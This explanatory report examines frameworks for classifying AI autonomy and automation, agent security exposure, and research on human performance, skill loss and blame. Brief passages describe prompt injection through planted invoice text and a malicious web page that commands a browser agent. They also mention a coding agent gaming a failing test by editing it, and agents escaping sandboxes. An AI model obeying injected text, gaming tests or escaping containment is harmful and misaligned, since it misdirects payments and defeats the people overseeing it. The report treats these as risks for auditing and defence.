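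The scoring method can matter more than the choice of model. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* rescored one set of runs and got a success rate of 21.7% when any use of the attacker's target tool counted, but 1.2% when the details of the action also had to match. The looser method would be useless for the invented assistant, because the assistant writes to the payment queue whenever it does its job properly. An auditor who plants instructions in test invoices should check which account and amount entered the queue. The auditor should also confirm that the planted text reached the model, since in one test a fault removed 91% of the attacks before they reached the agent, and the test still counted them as trials.

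### What deployed agents can reach

The *AI Agent Index* shows how common these channels are in products already in use. Staufer and colleagues included only agents with write access to a computer, so all 30 can act as well as read. The five browser agents click, type and navigate on web pages. Eight of the 13 platforms that businesses use to build their own agents let those agents update customer records and similar data. Four of the 30 products edit files and run terminal commands.

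Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP, a standard for connecting agents to data and tools. Only six, all business platforms, support Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents. This suggests that connecting an agent to more data and tools is much more common than preparing it to cooperate with other agents. But protocol support reflects only what customers can connect, and agents can also cooperate in other ways.

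On six of the business platforms, an event such as a new e-mail can start an agent that then works without human involvement. An outsider could start such an agent by writing to it. An inventory should therefore note which channels can start the system as well as which ones it reads.

Documented safeguards are much less common than access. Staufer and colleagues found descriptions of sandboxing, which isolates an agent from the rest of a computer or network, for nine of the 30 agents. They found documented defences against prompt injection for seven, and no documented safeguards for another nine. Two of the five browser agents had documented vulnerabilities to prompt injection, including Comet, where text on a malicious web page could act as a command.

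Products also limit access in different ways. ChatGPT Agent works on a separate virtual computer, and its terminal has limited network access. HubSpot's Breeze agents mainly use a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the damage they can do outside the company.

The *Index* describes products as of 31 December 2025 and relies on public information and correspondence with developers. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. The entries may therefore omit safeguards that exist and include some that don't work. Customers also choose many of the connections, so two companies that buy the same agent may need very different inventories.

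## Combining the four answers into a level of autonomy

Simmler and Frischknecht combine the answers on the four dimensions into one of five levels of autonomy. In the table, a "yes" always means more autonomy, so the first two questions are about non-transparency and indetermination. The examples come from their paper.

| Level | Non-transparent? | Indetermined? | Adaptable? | Open? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
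| 1. Deterministic system | No | No | No | No | A simple calculator |
| 2. Non-transparent system | Yes | No | No | No | A program that weighs several factors in a way its operator can't fully trace |
| 3. Indetermined system | Yes | Yes | No | No | A program with a built-in chance factor |
| 4. Adaptable system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A program that uses a machine-learning algorithm |
| 5. Open system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A machine-learning program connected to an internet database that supplies new data to learn from |

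Each level adds one property and keeps the earlier ones, so the level is enough to work out all four answers. Social scientists call this a Guttman scale. A school arithmetic test is one if every child who can divide can also multiply, and every child who can multiply can also add. A child who passes two of the three parts must then have passed addition and multiplication. But if some children can multiply and not add, a score of two no longer shows which parts a child passed. Similarly, if real systems acquire the four properties in a different order, an autonomy level no longer shows which properties a system has.

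### The profiles without a level

Four yes-or-no answers can combine in 16 ways, and the scale includes five of them. Simmler and Frischknecht would dismiss some of the other 11 as impossible. They hold that a system that can learn can't be completely determined or traced, because its input and its route to an output may change.

Eight of the 16 profiles include learning. Only two of those eight are both non-transparent and indetermined, and they are levels 4 and 5. The premise rules out the other six, which leaves ten possible profiles. Five of the ten have a level, and these five do not:

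| Non-transparent? | Indetermined? | Adaptable? | Open? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | No | A payment program that picks at random between two equally urgent invoices and records the draw |
| No | No | No | Yes | A program that copies the lowest price from any shop's web page |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | The same price program, set to check ten shops at random and record which ones |
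| Yes | No | No | Yes | A fixed spam filter that scores e-mail from anyone, always gives the same message the same score, and can't be traced by its users |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A language-model agent that searches the web but keeps no memory between sessions |

A system can vary its output and still be traceable, because a program can record its random draws and anyone who reads the record can then follow every step. Simmler and Frischknecht combine the two properties at level 3, which they describe roughly as a system that gives incomplete information about its steps and also varies its output. One could defend the scale if variation always made a system harder to trace, and the first and third rows would then disappear.

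The defence would still leave three rows, all open systems that don't learn. The paper gives reasons for ranking openness above learning, but no reason to think a system must learn before it can take in outside data.

A scale that adds one property at a time can include only five of the 16 profiles, and changing the order of the steps would only change which profiles are left out. If openness came before adaptability, the web-searching agent in the last row would be at level 4, but a learning program with restricted sources would no longer have a level.

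### A learning system that anyone can trace

A small program is enough to test the premise about learning. Suppose the invented company uses one to hold any invoice more than 50% above the supplier's average. Whenever a clerk approves a held invoice, the program moves the average a quarter of the way towards the approved amount and records the change.

The average starts at €1,000, so the limit is €1,500. An invoice for €1,600 arrives, and the program holds it. The clerk approves it, which raises the average to €1,150 and the limit to €1,725. When another invoice for €1,600 arrives a month later, the program lets it through.

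The program has learned from experience, and its behaviour has changed permanently. But anyone with the record and a calculator can explain both decisions, so the program is fully transparent.

Whether the program is determined depends on which of the paper's two definitions one uses. If the same input must always give the same output, the program isn't determined, because two invoices for €1,600 had different results. It is determined if each state must fix the next, because the current average is part of the program's state, and the same average and invoice always produce the same decision. Under either definition, the program has one of the six profiles that the premise rules out.

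The premise is more reasonable for large models. If software updated billions of parameters every night, a complete log would list every changed number, but nobody could use it to explain why the model now matched an invoice to a different order. A memory made of written notes is an intermediate case, since a developer can read the notes but can't be sure how the model will use them. The premise is therefore a workable rule of thumb for large models, but it isn't true of learning in general. Without the premise, all 16 profiles are possible, and 11 of them have no level.

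### The invented assistant with and without memory

By the earlier tests, the hypothetical invoice assistant is non-transparent to the clerk, indetermined and open. It also learns when its memory is on, which puts it at level 5. If the memory is off, the assistant has the profile in the last row of the table of gaps, which has no level.

Rounding the assistant to Level 3 or Level 5 would be misleading. If it were rated Level 3, a manager might assume that its sources are restricted and see no need to guard against instructions hidden in invoices. If it were rated Level 5, the company might assume that it learns and pay for monthly tests of a memory that the company has switched off.

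Rounding down would also exaggerate the effect of the switch. The assistant would fall from level 5 to level 3 after a single change, although strangers could influence it just as easily as before. If the company instead kept the memory on and restricted what the assistant reads, the level would fall only to 4, even though this might well improve security more.

The level also depends on the observer. The developer passed the tracing test that the clerk failed. To the developer, the assistant with memory is transparent, indetermined, adaptable and open, which is impossible if learning always makes a system untraceable. Under a strict reading of transparency, this combination does not arise, because every language model is opaque to everyone.

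### Four tools in Swiss policing and prisons

Between April 2019 and February 2020, researchers interviewed 32 experts from 14 of Switzerland's 26 cantons about algorithms in criminal justice. Of the 25 interviews, 11 were with people from the penal system and 14 with police officials. The researchers concluded that the prevailing level of automation and technical autonomy was low, but didn't place individual tools on either scale. The classifications in this table are inferences from the researchers' descriptions of the tools, and no one has confirmed them by testing.

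| Tool | Non-transparent? | Indetermined? | Adaptable? | Open? | Level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRECOBS | Disputed | No | Unclear | No | 1 or 2, or 4 if it learns |
| Dynamic Risk Analysis System | Yes, to the police | No | No | No | 2 |
| Prison triage tool | Probably not | No | No | No | 1 |
| IBM Watson | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Debatable | Can't be settled from the description |

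Three cantons used PRECOBS to forecast burglaries. It relies on the "near repeat" pattern, in which one burglary makes others nearby more likely. The software takes the time, place, method, target and damage from police records and compares them with lists of signs that another burglary will or won't follow. The use of a key, for example, counts against a repeat.

The programmers entered these if–then rules in advance, so PRECOBS appears to be determined. Representatives of two of the three cantons found its workings clearly understandable, while those of the third called the algorithm not fully transparent. If PRECOBS doesn't learn, these answers put it at level 1 or level 2.

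It is harder to decide whether PRECOBS learns. Successful predictions go back into its data, so the researchers called it a "learning" system, in quotation marks, but denied that it used machine learning in the narrower sense. If the software adds the results itself and they change later forecasts, it is adaptable. Under the premise about learning, an assessor would then also have to call it indetermined and non-transparent, and place it at level 4, even though its rules are fixed. That would be an odd result for software that the sociologists Egbert and Heimstädt describe as technically rather unadvanced. PRECOBS may be a more elaborate version of the invoice-limit program, with a profile that the scale excludes.

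PRECOBS also falls below level 1 of automation if the function is preventing burglaries. At level 1 a machine suggests options, but interviewees said PRECOBS recommended no action. It identified areas at risk, and police officers checked each result and decided whether to send more patrols. In the four-stage model of automation, it gathers and analyses information but does not help choose or carry out actions. Marking an area as risky could, however, count as suggesting a patrol there, which would put PRECOBS at level 1.

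The Dynamic Risk Analysis System estimates the likelihood of severe violence against an intimate partner. At least five cantons had acquired it, though some had since partly abandoned it. An officer answers 39 questions, each with a risk score from 0 to 5, and at least 50 interacting rules turn the answers into a total and four partial results. The rules are fixed, so the same answers should always give the same score, although two officers might answer the questions differently. The interviewed users knew nothing about how the software weighted or combined the answers, which matches the paper's example of level 2 almost exactly. A developer who knows the rules might put the tool at level 1.

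The prison triage tool selects offenders for closer assessment. It takes answers from an offender's police file and criminal record, adds them up using fixed weights, and applies thresholds to sort the case into category A, B or C. The tool is at level 1 if officials can see the weights, because they could then repeat the calculation by hand, and at level 2 if they can't.

The triage tool is simple, but it may be the most automated of the four. The researchers found no automated decisions in forensic assessment after the tool had identified a need for a closer look, which leaves open how much control people have over the first step. Sorting cases is at level 2 of automation if staff have to confirm each category, and at level 4 or 5 if cases move on without anyone's consent or veto. Wrong sorting can harm an offender even if the tool has low technical autonomy.

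Some police forces used IBM Watson to find patterns in large collections of seized digital evidence. It resembles the paper's example for level 4 because it used machine learning and natural language processing, but the interviews don't establish whether it kept learning as the police used it or whether it gave the same results twice. Openness is also debatable, because the police choose which devices to seize but suspects and strangers wrote much of what is on them. Interviewees raised no concerns about transparency in crime analysis because, they said, none of the tools made complex calculations, which is hard to reconcile with the description of Watson.

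### Two revisions of the scale

Simmler and Frischknecht expected technology to outgrow their levels and thought others could easily extend them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* extends them by splitting openness into two dimensions, cooperation and self-modification. A system is cooperative if it can change how it interacts with its environment with the help of people or other AI systems, for example by adding an input channel. It is self-modifying if it can change its own components or copy itself without human help. The resulting scale has six levels, the highest of which is "autopoietic", or self-making.

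The revision keeps cooperation from the original question about openness but has no separate question about gathering data flexibly. The invented assistant reads text from strangers, but it doesn't cooperate with other systems in this sense or rewrite itself, so it would be at level 3 with its memory off and level 4 with it on. The gap has closed only because the revision no longer has a question about who can write what the assistant reads.

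This assumes that the word "transparent" in the top four levels is a mistake. Read literally, the word would make a system non-transparent at level 2 and transparent again at level 3, so later levels would no longer keep the properties of earlier ones.

The catalogue also links kinds of risk to levels. According to the catalogue, systems at higher levels pose all the risks of lower ones and more. It places misuse at the non-transparent level, specification gaming (meeting the literal goal but not its purpose) at the adaptable level, and escaping from a sandbox at the highest level.

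These links are too simple. A model can learn specification gaming during training and keep doing it after release, when it no longer learns. For example, a coding agent without memory can make a failing test pass by editing the test. An agent with access to a command line could also escape from a badly built sandbox even if it can't copy or modify itself. A company that used the levels as a checklist might not check a level 3 agent for either risk.

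Adding a fifth dimension also leaves more profiles without a level. Five yes-or-no answers give 32 profiles, of which six have a level, so the share with a level falls from 31% to 19%.

The second revision comes from research on creative work. *Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) uses the levels to describe three relationships between people and AI. In "support", at levels 1 and 2, software handles technical chores such as adjusting the brightness of photographs. In "synergy", between levels 3 and 4, a writer might develop a story in dialogue with a language model. "Symbiosis", at levels 4 and 5, would join a person and a machine so closely that their contributions merge, perhaps through a brain–computer interface. The framework is conceptual, and its examples are imagined.

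Gaggioli and colleagues argue that progress in AI has blurred the boundaries between the higher levels. They write that current systems are beginning to show features of level 5, which people considered largely theoretical until recently. They suggest that future schemes may need finer distinctions or new kinds of autonomy.

The 2020 example of level 5, a learning program with an internet database, was hardly theoretical. But Gaggioli and colleagues are right that current systems are hard to place, for at least two reasons. First, the properties can now come in a different order, as in an agent that searches the web without learning, and finer steps between levels 4 and 5 wouldn't help with that. Second, it is disputed whether learning within a single conversation counts as learning.

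Their version of the scale adds to the difficulty. They redefine level 3 as a deterministic system that adapts to its user or surroundings, a profile that Simmler and Frischknecht consider impossible. The new wording also covers a thermostat, which responds to temperature but does not learn. They also expect the workings of symbiotic systems to be visible to the user, whereas levels 4 and 5 of the original scale are non-transparent by definition.

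"Level 3" now has three different meanings:

| Scheme | Non-transparent? | Indetermined? | Adaptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmler and Frischknecht | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, as printed | No | Yes | No |
| Gaggioli and colleagues | Not specified | No | Yes |

A vendor could truthfully call a product level 3 because its output never varies, but a buyer who knew only the 2020 paper would expect its output to vary.

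### One level or four answers

A single level of autonomy is easy to remember and compare. Combined with the level of automation, it places a system at one of 25 positions on a grid, so a manager with 40 systems can see them all at a glance. Simmler and Frischknecht suggest that later research could sort these positions into low, medium and high groups, with more monitoring and precautions for the higher groups.

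However, the level saves little effort, because an assessor has to answer all four questions to work it out. If a system fits the scale, its level contains the same information as the four answers; otherwise, the assessor has to leave the level blank or change an answer.

The order of the levels is also a poor guide to how closely a company should watch a system. Suppose a company uses a learning program that reads only the company's own files and an agent that reads the whole web but never learns. Both are non-transparent and indetermined, and each has one further property, but the learning program is at level 4 and the agent has no level. The learning program could drift from the version the company approved, so the company needs to retest it regularly. The agent could follow a stranger's instructions, so the company needs to restrict what it can do. Calling one system more autonomous wouldn't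 help the company choose between these precautions.

Other schemes that merge several dimensions into a level can have the same problem. Hasan and colleagues base their five levels for software teams on four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, breaking it into steps, starting it, and changing how people and the AI work together. An agent that starts when an e-mail arrives and then follows a fixed list of steps can start a task but not break one down. If each level adds one authority in the order listed, this agent fits no level. They do list the authorities beside each level, though, so readers can see what a number stands for.

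An autonomy profile avoids these problems by keeping the answers separate. It can also include the evidence for each answer and the person it applies to. For the invented assistant with its memory on, it might look like this:

| Dimension | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Not transparent to the clerk; transparent to the developer | The clerk identified the deciding item in 31 of 50 matches, and the developer in 47 |
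| Determinism | Indetermined | Decisions varied on 3 of 20 invoices, each run 50 times |
| Adaptability | Adaptable | After a month, 6 of 100 decisions had changed only with memory on |
| Openness | Open | Anyone who knows the address can send an attachment |

If the company switched the memory off, the third row would change to "not adaptable" and the openness row would stay the same. The auditor would still have to repeat the tests behind the first two rows, since the assistant's notes might have affected those results.

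A profile has drawbacks too. It takes up more space, and it doesn't rank systems whose answers differ in kind. A manager who wants a ranking has to decide which property matters most for the job. For paying invoices, that might be openness, because a stranger's text could redirect money. For a medical device, it might be adaptability. With a single scale, that choice is fixed in advance and is the same for every job.

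The company should therefore report the profile, with the date and the version of the system it tested. If the answers match one of the five levels, it can also give the level's number and say which scheme it comes from.

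## What changes for people as the machine does more

A more automated system leaves people less to do. They usually get better results while the machine works but tend to cope worse when it breaks down. Researchers have measured this trade-off since the early 1990s, mostly by comparing two or three versions of one system. They have done much less work on how technical autonomy affects people.

### Routine work and breakdowns

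In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked a system as more automated if it had a higher level within one of the four stages of work, or if it covered a later stage. For example, a program that recommends a treatment ranks above one that only suggests a diagnosis.

For each experiment, they compared the ranking by automation with the ranking by results. A correlation of +1 means a measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step. They used rankings because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. The drawback is that rankings ignore the size of a difference, so saving a second counts as much as saving a minute.

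| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All of these results were statistically significant except the one for workload, which narrowly missed. The average effects often did not appear in individual experiments. Of the 11 that measured awareness, five found a loss with more automation, four found no effect and two found a gain.

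The researchers called the trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. It was strongest in six experiments comparing systems that only gathered or analysed information with systems that also helped to choose the action. In these experiments, more automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation, so they can take over when the machine stops. Akash and colleagues add that misplaced trust does more harm when a system recommends an action than when it displays information, because the person has to follow or refuse the recommendation.

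The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis.

If the boundary is real, it lies at the bottom of Simmler and Frischknecht's scale, because the machine already offers options for action at level 1. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence on whether to let a machine propose actions at all than on whether to move from level 2 to level 4. In the invented company, a program that showed each invoice beside its purchase order and highlighted the differences would be below level 1. The company's assistant proposes a payment, so the clerks are already past the point where the losses seem to grow.

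The results on breakdowns cover only failures in which the machine stops and people do the task by hand. At the invented company, an outage would leave clerks to match two days of invoices, about 900, themselves. But the assistant can also fail by proposing a plausible wrong payment while everything appears normal. Research on driving has a similar gap. Of the 164 studies Kanaan and Donmez reviewed, only two included a systemic failure, such as automation that hides a faulty component or works as designed in conditions it wasn't designed for.

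### The control-room dispute

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, so it is unclear whether professionals show the same pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a simulator of a whole power plant. Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. They had to deal with a valve that failed to close.

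Awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance during the failure did not appear. In an earlier paper, Jamieson and Skraaning had given a reason to expect such a result. They hold that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind, so findings from simple tasks may not carry over to a power plant.

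Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most serious is that the automation never failed. The faulty valve was part of the plant, while the procedure system kept working and may have helped crews manage the fault. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare routine work with failures. With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference.

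Wickens and colleagues also disputed the measure of awareness, in which operators judged how important various readings were. An operator may know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Finally, the operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given those ratings little weight.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. Endsley renewed the criticism of the awareness measure in 2024. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that nobody had sufficiently validated any measure of awareness for process control. That is a fair defence of their choice, but it also means the main result rests on an uncertain measure.

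The objection about the valve matters most when applying the study. In the invented company, a forged invoice is like the faulty valve because the problem lies outside the assistant, and a more automated assistant might help clerks spot it. A wrong match by the assistant would be like a fault in the procedure system, which the crews never faced. The experiment is good evidence that professionals can use more automation without losing track of their work, but we can't infer much from it about what happens when the automation makes the mistake.

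Other evidence from demanding workplaces fits the lumberjack effect better. A separate experiment compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of emergency procedures in nuclear plants. More automation improved performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced awareness of the situation. In 2019, Gawron documented 26 automation-related accidents and incidents in aviation, and 58% of them involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost awareness of the situation. This count leaves out any accidents that the same automation prevented.

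Earlier findings on drivers' attention and workload are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. Some found a harmful change in workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

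### People with AI against either alone

Studies of automation usually compare more automated help with less, while studies of AI often test whether a person and a program do better together than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Developers have since replaced the systems tested, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest.

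The effect size is Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
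| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI helped people on average, but the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is level 1 or 2 of automation. The AI working alone corresponds to the top of the scale. So where the AI was better than the person, full automation would have scored higher than keeping a person in charge, at least on the measures the experimenters chose.

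Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so people must have changed at least four of the AI's right answers to wrong ones for every 100 reviews. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

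A person who can overrule a machine makes the system more accurate only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. The invented clerks rejected 40 payments. If all 40 were wrong, the clerks improved accuracy, even though they missed another 60 errors. If they had also blocked 50 correct payments, the assistant would have been more accurate without them. The company might still want to keep the clerks, because blocking a correct payment delays it, while letting a wrong one through can lose the whole amount.

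The finding about which partner is better will probably hold for longer than the averages. If AI becomes better than people at more kinds of decisions, more workplaces will resemble the hotel reviews case, unless people also get better at knowing when to overrule it. Dividing the work in advance might help too, but only three of the experiments gave separate parts of a task to the person and the AI. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps or hurts.

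Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference overall. A later reanalysis of the same papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggests why explanations may have failed. In most of the experiments, people were never told whether their decisions had been right. When people got both explanations and that feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than either alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse performance than the better of the two alone. The experiments differed in many other ways, so new ones would have to vary the feedback directly to show that it was the cause.

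Invoice clerks can't easily learn this way. If a supplier complains about a wrong payment three weeks later, another department may handle it, and the clerk who approved the payment may never hear about it. The company could pass such complaints back to the clerks and, after each planted-error test, tell them which errors they missed. The transparency experiments suggest that a fuller display wouldn't show them those errors.

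### Doctors' skill after AI assistance

People who rely on a machine may lose the skill to work without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software marks possible polyps on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. The software gathers and analyses information without proposing an action, so it is below level 1 of automation.

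*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that raised concern. The researchers looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had done without AI. In the three months before their clinics introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, still working without it, they did so in 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

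The doctors didn't switch to AI at random, and the study had no comparison group. A change in the mix of patients or in the season could explain some of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Norwegian doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025 and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

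| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Once they no longer had it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had used it.

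The inexperienced doctors' 36.3% mostly reflects who did the colonoscopies rather than a lasting gain. The three of the seven doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start performed only 17, 25 and 14 colonoscopies in the last phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between doctors, the apparent gain almost vanished. With so few procedures, the trial also can't show what happened to those three doctors' skill.

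The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 points, and the Polish results, expressed on the same basis, with a fall as small as about 2. A real fall of 2 to 5 points would fit both, although the studies counted different things. The Norwegian trial compared each doctor's results across phases, but every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the trial couldn't fully separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

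Using AI may affect doctors differently in training than in later practice. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could account for much of the result.

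None of these studies compared two levels of automation, so they don't show whether doctors would lose more skill if the software also decided which polyps to remove. The invented company would have to test its own clerks by having them match a random set of invoices without the assistant, once before it goes live and again a year later. The company would need about 435 invoices each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, so a hundred would be too few.

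### Whom people blame

The taxonomy was partly meant for lawyers, and Simmler has tested how people assign blame when a machine is involved. In December 2018 she gave students at a Swiss university written cases and asked them whom they would hold criminally responsible. They could name several people or organisations. The 799 students who completed the survey were 20 years old on average, and about a third had attended a course in criminal law.

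Students judged four cases: a train derailed and killed five people; a badly parked car delayed firefighters; a hospital misjudged the urgency of a pregnant woman's condition and she died; and a telecom company's customer-service chat insulted a customer. Each case had four versions. In the first, a person acted without a machine. In the second, a machine assisted, and in the third it had control. In the fourth, the machine had control and could also learn. Every student judged each case once and saw each degree of machine involvement once.

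When the machine only assisted, 80.5% of students blamed the user, compared with 26.8% when it had control. Assistance mainly added other people to blame rather than excusing the user. Students named an average of 1.12 parties when there was no machine and 1.63 when a machine assisted.

Once the machine had control, blame moved largely to companies, with 48.4% of students blaming the software company. The share blaming the organisation that used the machine rose from 22.1% when its employee acted without a machine to 40.9% when the machine had control and could learn. At most 7.2% blamed the machine itself in any version. At most 12.2% blamed nobody, although some scholars fear a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for what a machine does. Swiss criminal law gives companies only a small role, however, so a court might be unable to punish those the students blamed.

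Adding the ability to learn had little effect on whom students blamed. The clearest change was for the programmer, blamed by 23.0% of students when the machine had control and 14.4% when it could also learn. Students may have thought a programmer has less control over a machine that changes itself. The share who blamed the software company fell only from 48.4% to 43.7%.

Simmler's four degrees don't match the taxonomy's levels. The first involves no machine, and the second includes both a train autopilot that the driver could override, as at level 3 of automation, and a parking app that only recommended a space, as at level 1. When the machine had control of the train, the driver couldn't intervene, as at level 4 or 5. Blame therefore seems to change most when people lose the power to stop an action, but the survey can't show whether it also shifts between levels 1, 2 and 3.

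The cases also differed in who had made a mistake. When the autopilot only assisted, the driver, who should have been watching it, intervened too late. When it had control, someone had programmed it wrongly. This difference, rather than the level of automation, may explain part of the fall from 80.5% to 26.8%. The study also can't show that technical autonomy matters less than automation, because it varied only adaptability, not transparency, determinism or openness, and added learning only when the machine already had control.

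If the students' judgements carried over to the invented company, removing the clerk's approval would move blame for a wrong payment from the clerk to the company and its software supplier. Keeping the approval would leave most of the blame with the clerk, which would be hard on one who approves payments without any real review, because the records would show a person in control.

### How people see more autonomous machines

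Frischknecht (2021), who co-wrote the taxonomy, tested the second scale in an online experiment. Participants read short descriptions of systems with different levels of technical autonomy, then judged each system's warmth and competence, the two qualities by which people commonly judge one another. She also asked them about two kinds of mind: agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel).

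People credited the more autonomous systems with more competence and agency, but not with more warmth or capacity for experience. They were judging descriptions of the systems, though, and people who have worked with a system for months may judge it by its mistakes.

A high autonomy score doesn't imply a better system, so the result about competence is a reason for caution. If clerks took the assistant's ability to learn as a sign of competence, they might check its payments less. This is a guess, because Frischknecht measured what people thought of the systems rather than how closely they checked them.

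### Whether both scales matter

There is reasonable evidence that performance and blame both change as the machine takes over more of the work, although most experiments compare only a few levels of automation. The evidence that technical autonomy matters is thinner and varies by dimension. Researchers have tested transparency many times and found modest, uneven benefits. The evidence on adaptability is Simmler's finding about programmers, and no comparable study isolates determinism or openness.

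Technical autonomy could still affect performance in ways that these experiments weren't designed to detect. Suppose the clerks learn from feedback that the assistant often confuses two suppliers with similar names. They can then check those suppliers' invoices more carefully. If the assistant also learns, it may stop confusing those suppliers and start making mistakes with others, so the clerks would be checking the wrong invoices. Random variation in its output would make any pattern harder to find.

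An experiment could test this by varying both scales at once. Half the clerks would approve every payment and half would have only a veto. Within each half, the assistant's memory would be on for some clerks and off for others. The experimenters would plant the same errors for all four groups and tell every clerk afterwards which ones they had missed. If memory lowered the catch rate only among clerks with only a veto, a company could not predict how many errors its clerks would miss without knowing both the level of automation and whether the assistant learns.

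## Choosing how much control to give

A company can use the two scales to describe a system, but not to decide how much control the system should have. Simmler and Frischknecht also leave out the earlier question of whether a machine should do the task at all. They think that question is essential to judging a system's legitimacy, but that nobody can answer it in the abstract. On control, they advise only that higher levels need more monitoring and precautions, and they leave the choice of precautions to later research.

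The FAA's *Automation*, part of a US aviation design standard, allows engineers to automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing people's involvement, awareness or ability to do the task. Taken literally, the rule forbids most automation, since a machine that takes over work nearly always leaves people less involved. The rule may suit a cockpit better than an accounts office, because a pilot might have only seconds to take over, while a clerk usually has days.

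*The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, looks instead at how much work checking takes. If checking an output takes much less work than producing it, as when software copies fields from a document, the tool is worth using even if people check everything. The tool isn't worth using if checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. In the invented company, a clerk can quickly compare an invoice with its purchase order. But to check whether the assistant was right to withhold payment over a late delivery, the clerk would have to read the contract and the correspondence, and might as well make the decision.

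### Proposing a level and testing it

Parasuraman and colleagues describe a procedure for choosing a level of automation for each of their four stages. An engineer first proposes the levels, then considers how they would affect people's workload, awareness of the situation, tendency to over-rely on the machine, and skill. If the proposal passes, the engineer considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful its errors would be. If it fails either check, the engineer changes the levels and starts again.

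Suppose the invented company first proposes that the assistant gather and analyse everything, while a clerk approves each payment. Carefully checking 10,000 invoices a month at 90 seconds each would take 250 hours, more than one full-time job. The clerk would see only the order the assistant had fetched, and would get little practice at finding orders without it. The planted-error test suggests that clerks over-rely on the assistant, since they caught only 40% of the errors.

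The company could next propose level 4 for routine invoices, so the assistant would pay them by itself and report them afterwards. A clerk would approve the riskiest 20%, and checking those carefully would take 50 hours. If that 20% contained 60 of the month's 100 errors, 3% of the invoices the clerk saw would be wrong instead of 1%, which might make the clerk more alert. But the clerk would know less about the other 8,000 payments. To keep up their skill, the company could ask each clerk to match a small batch by hand every month.

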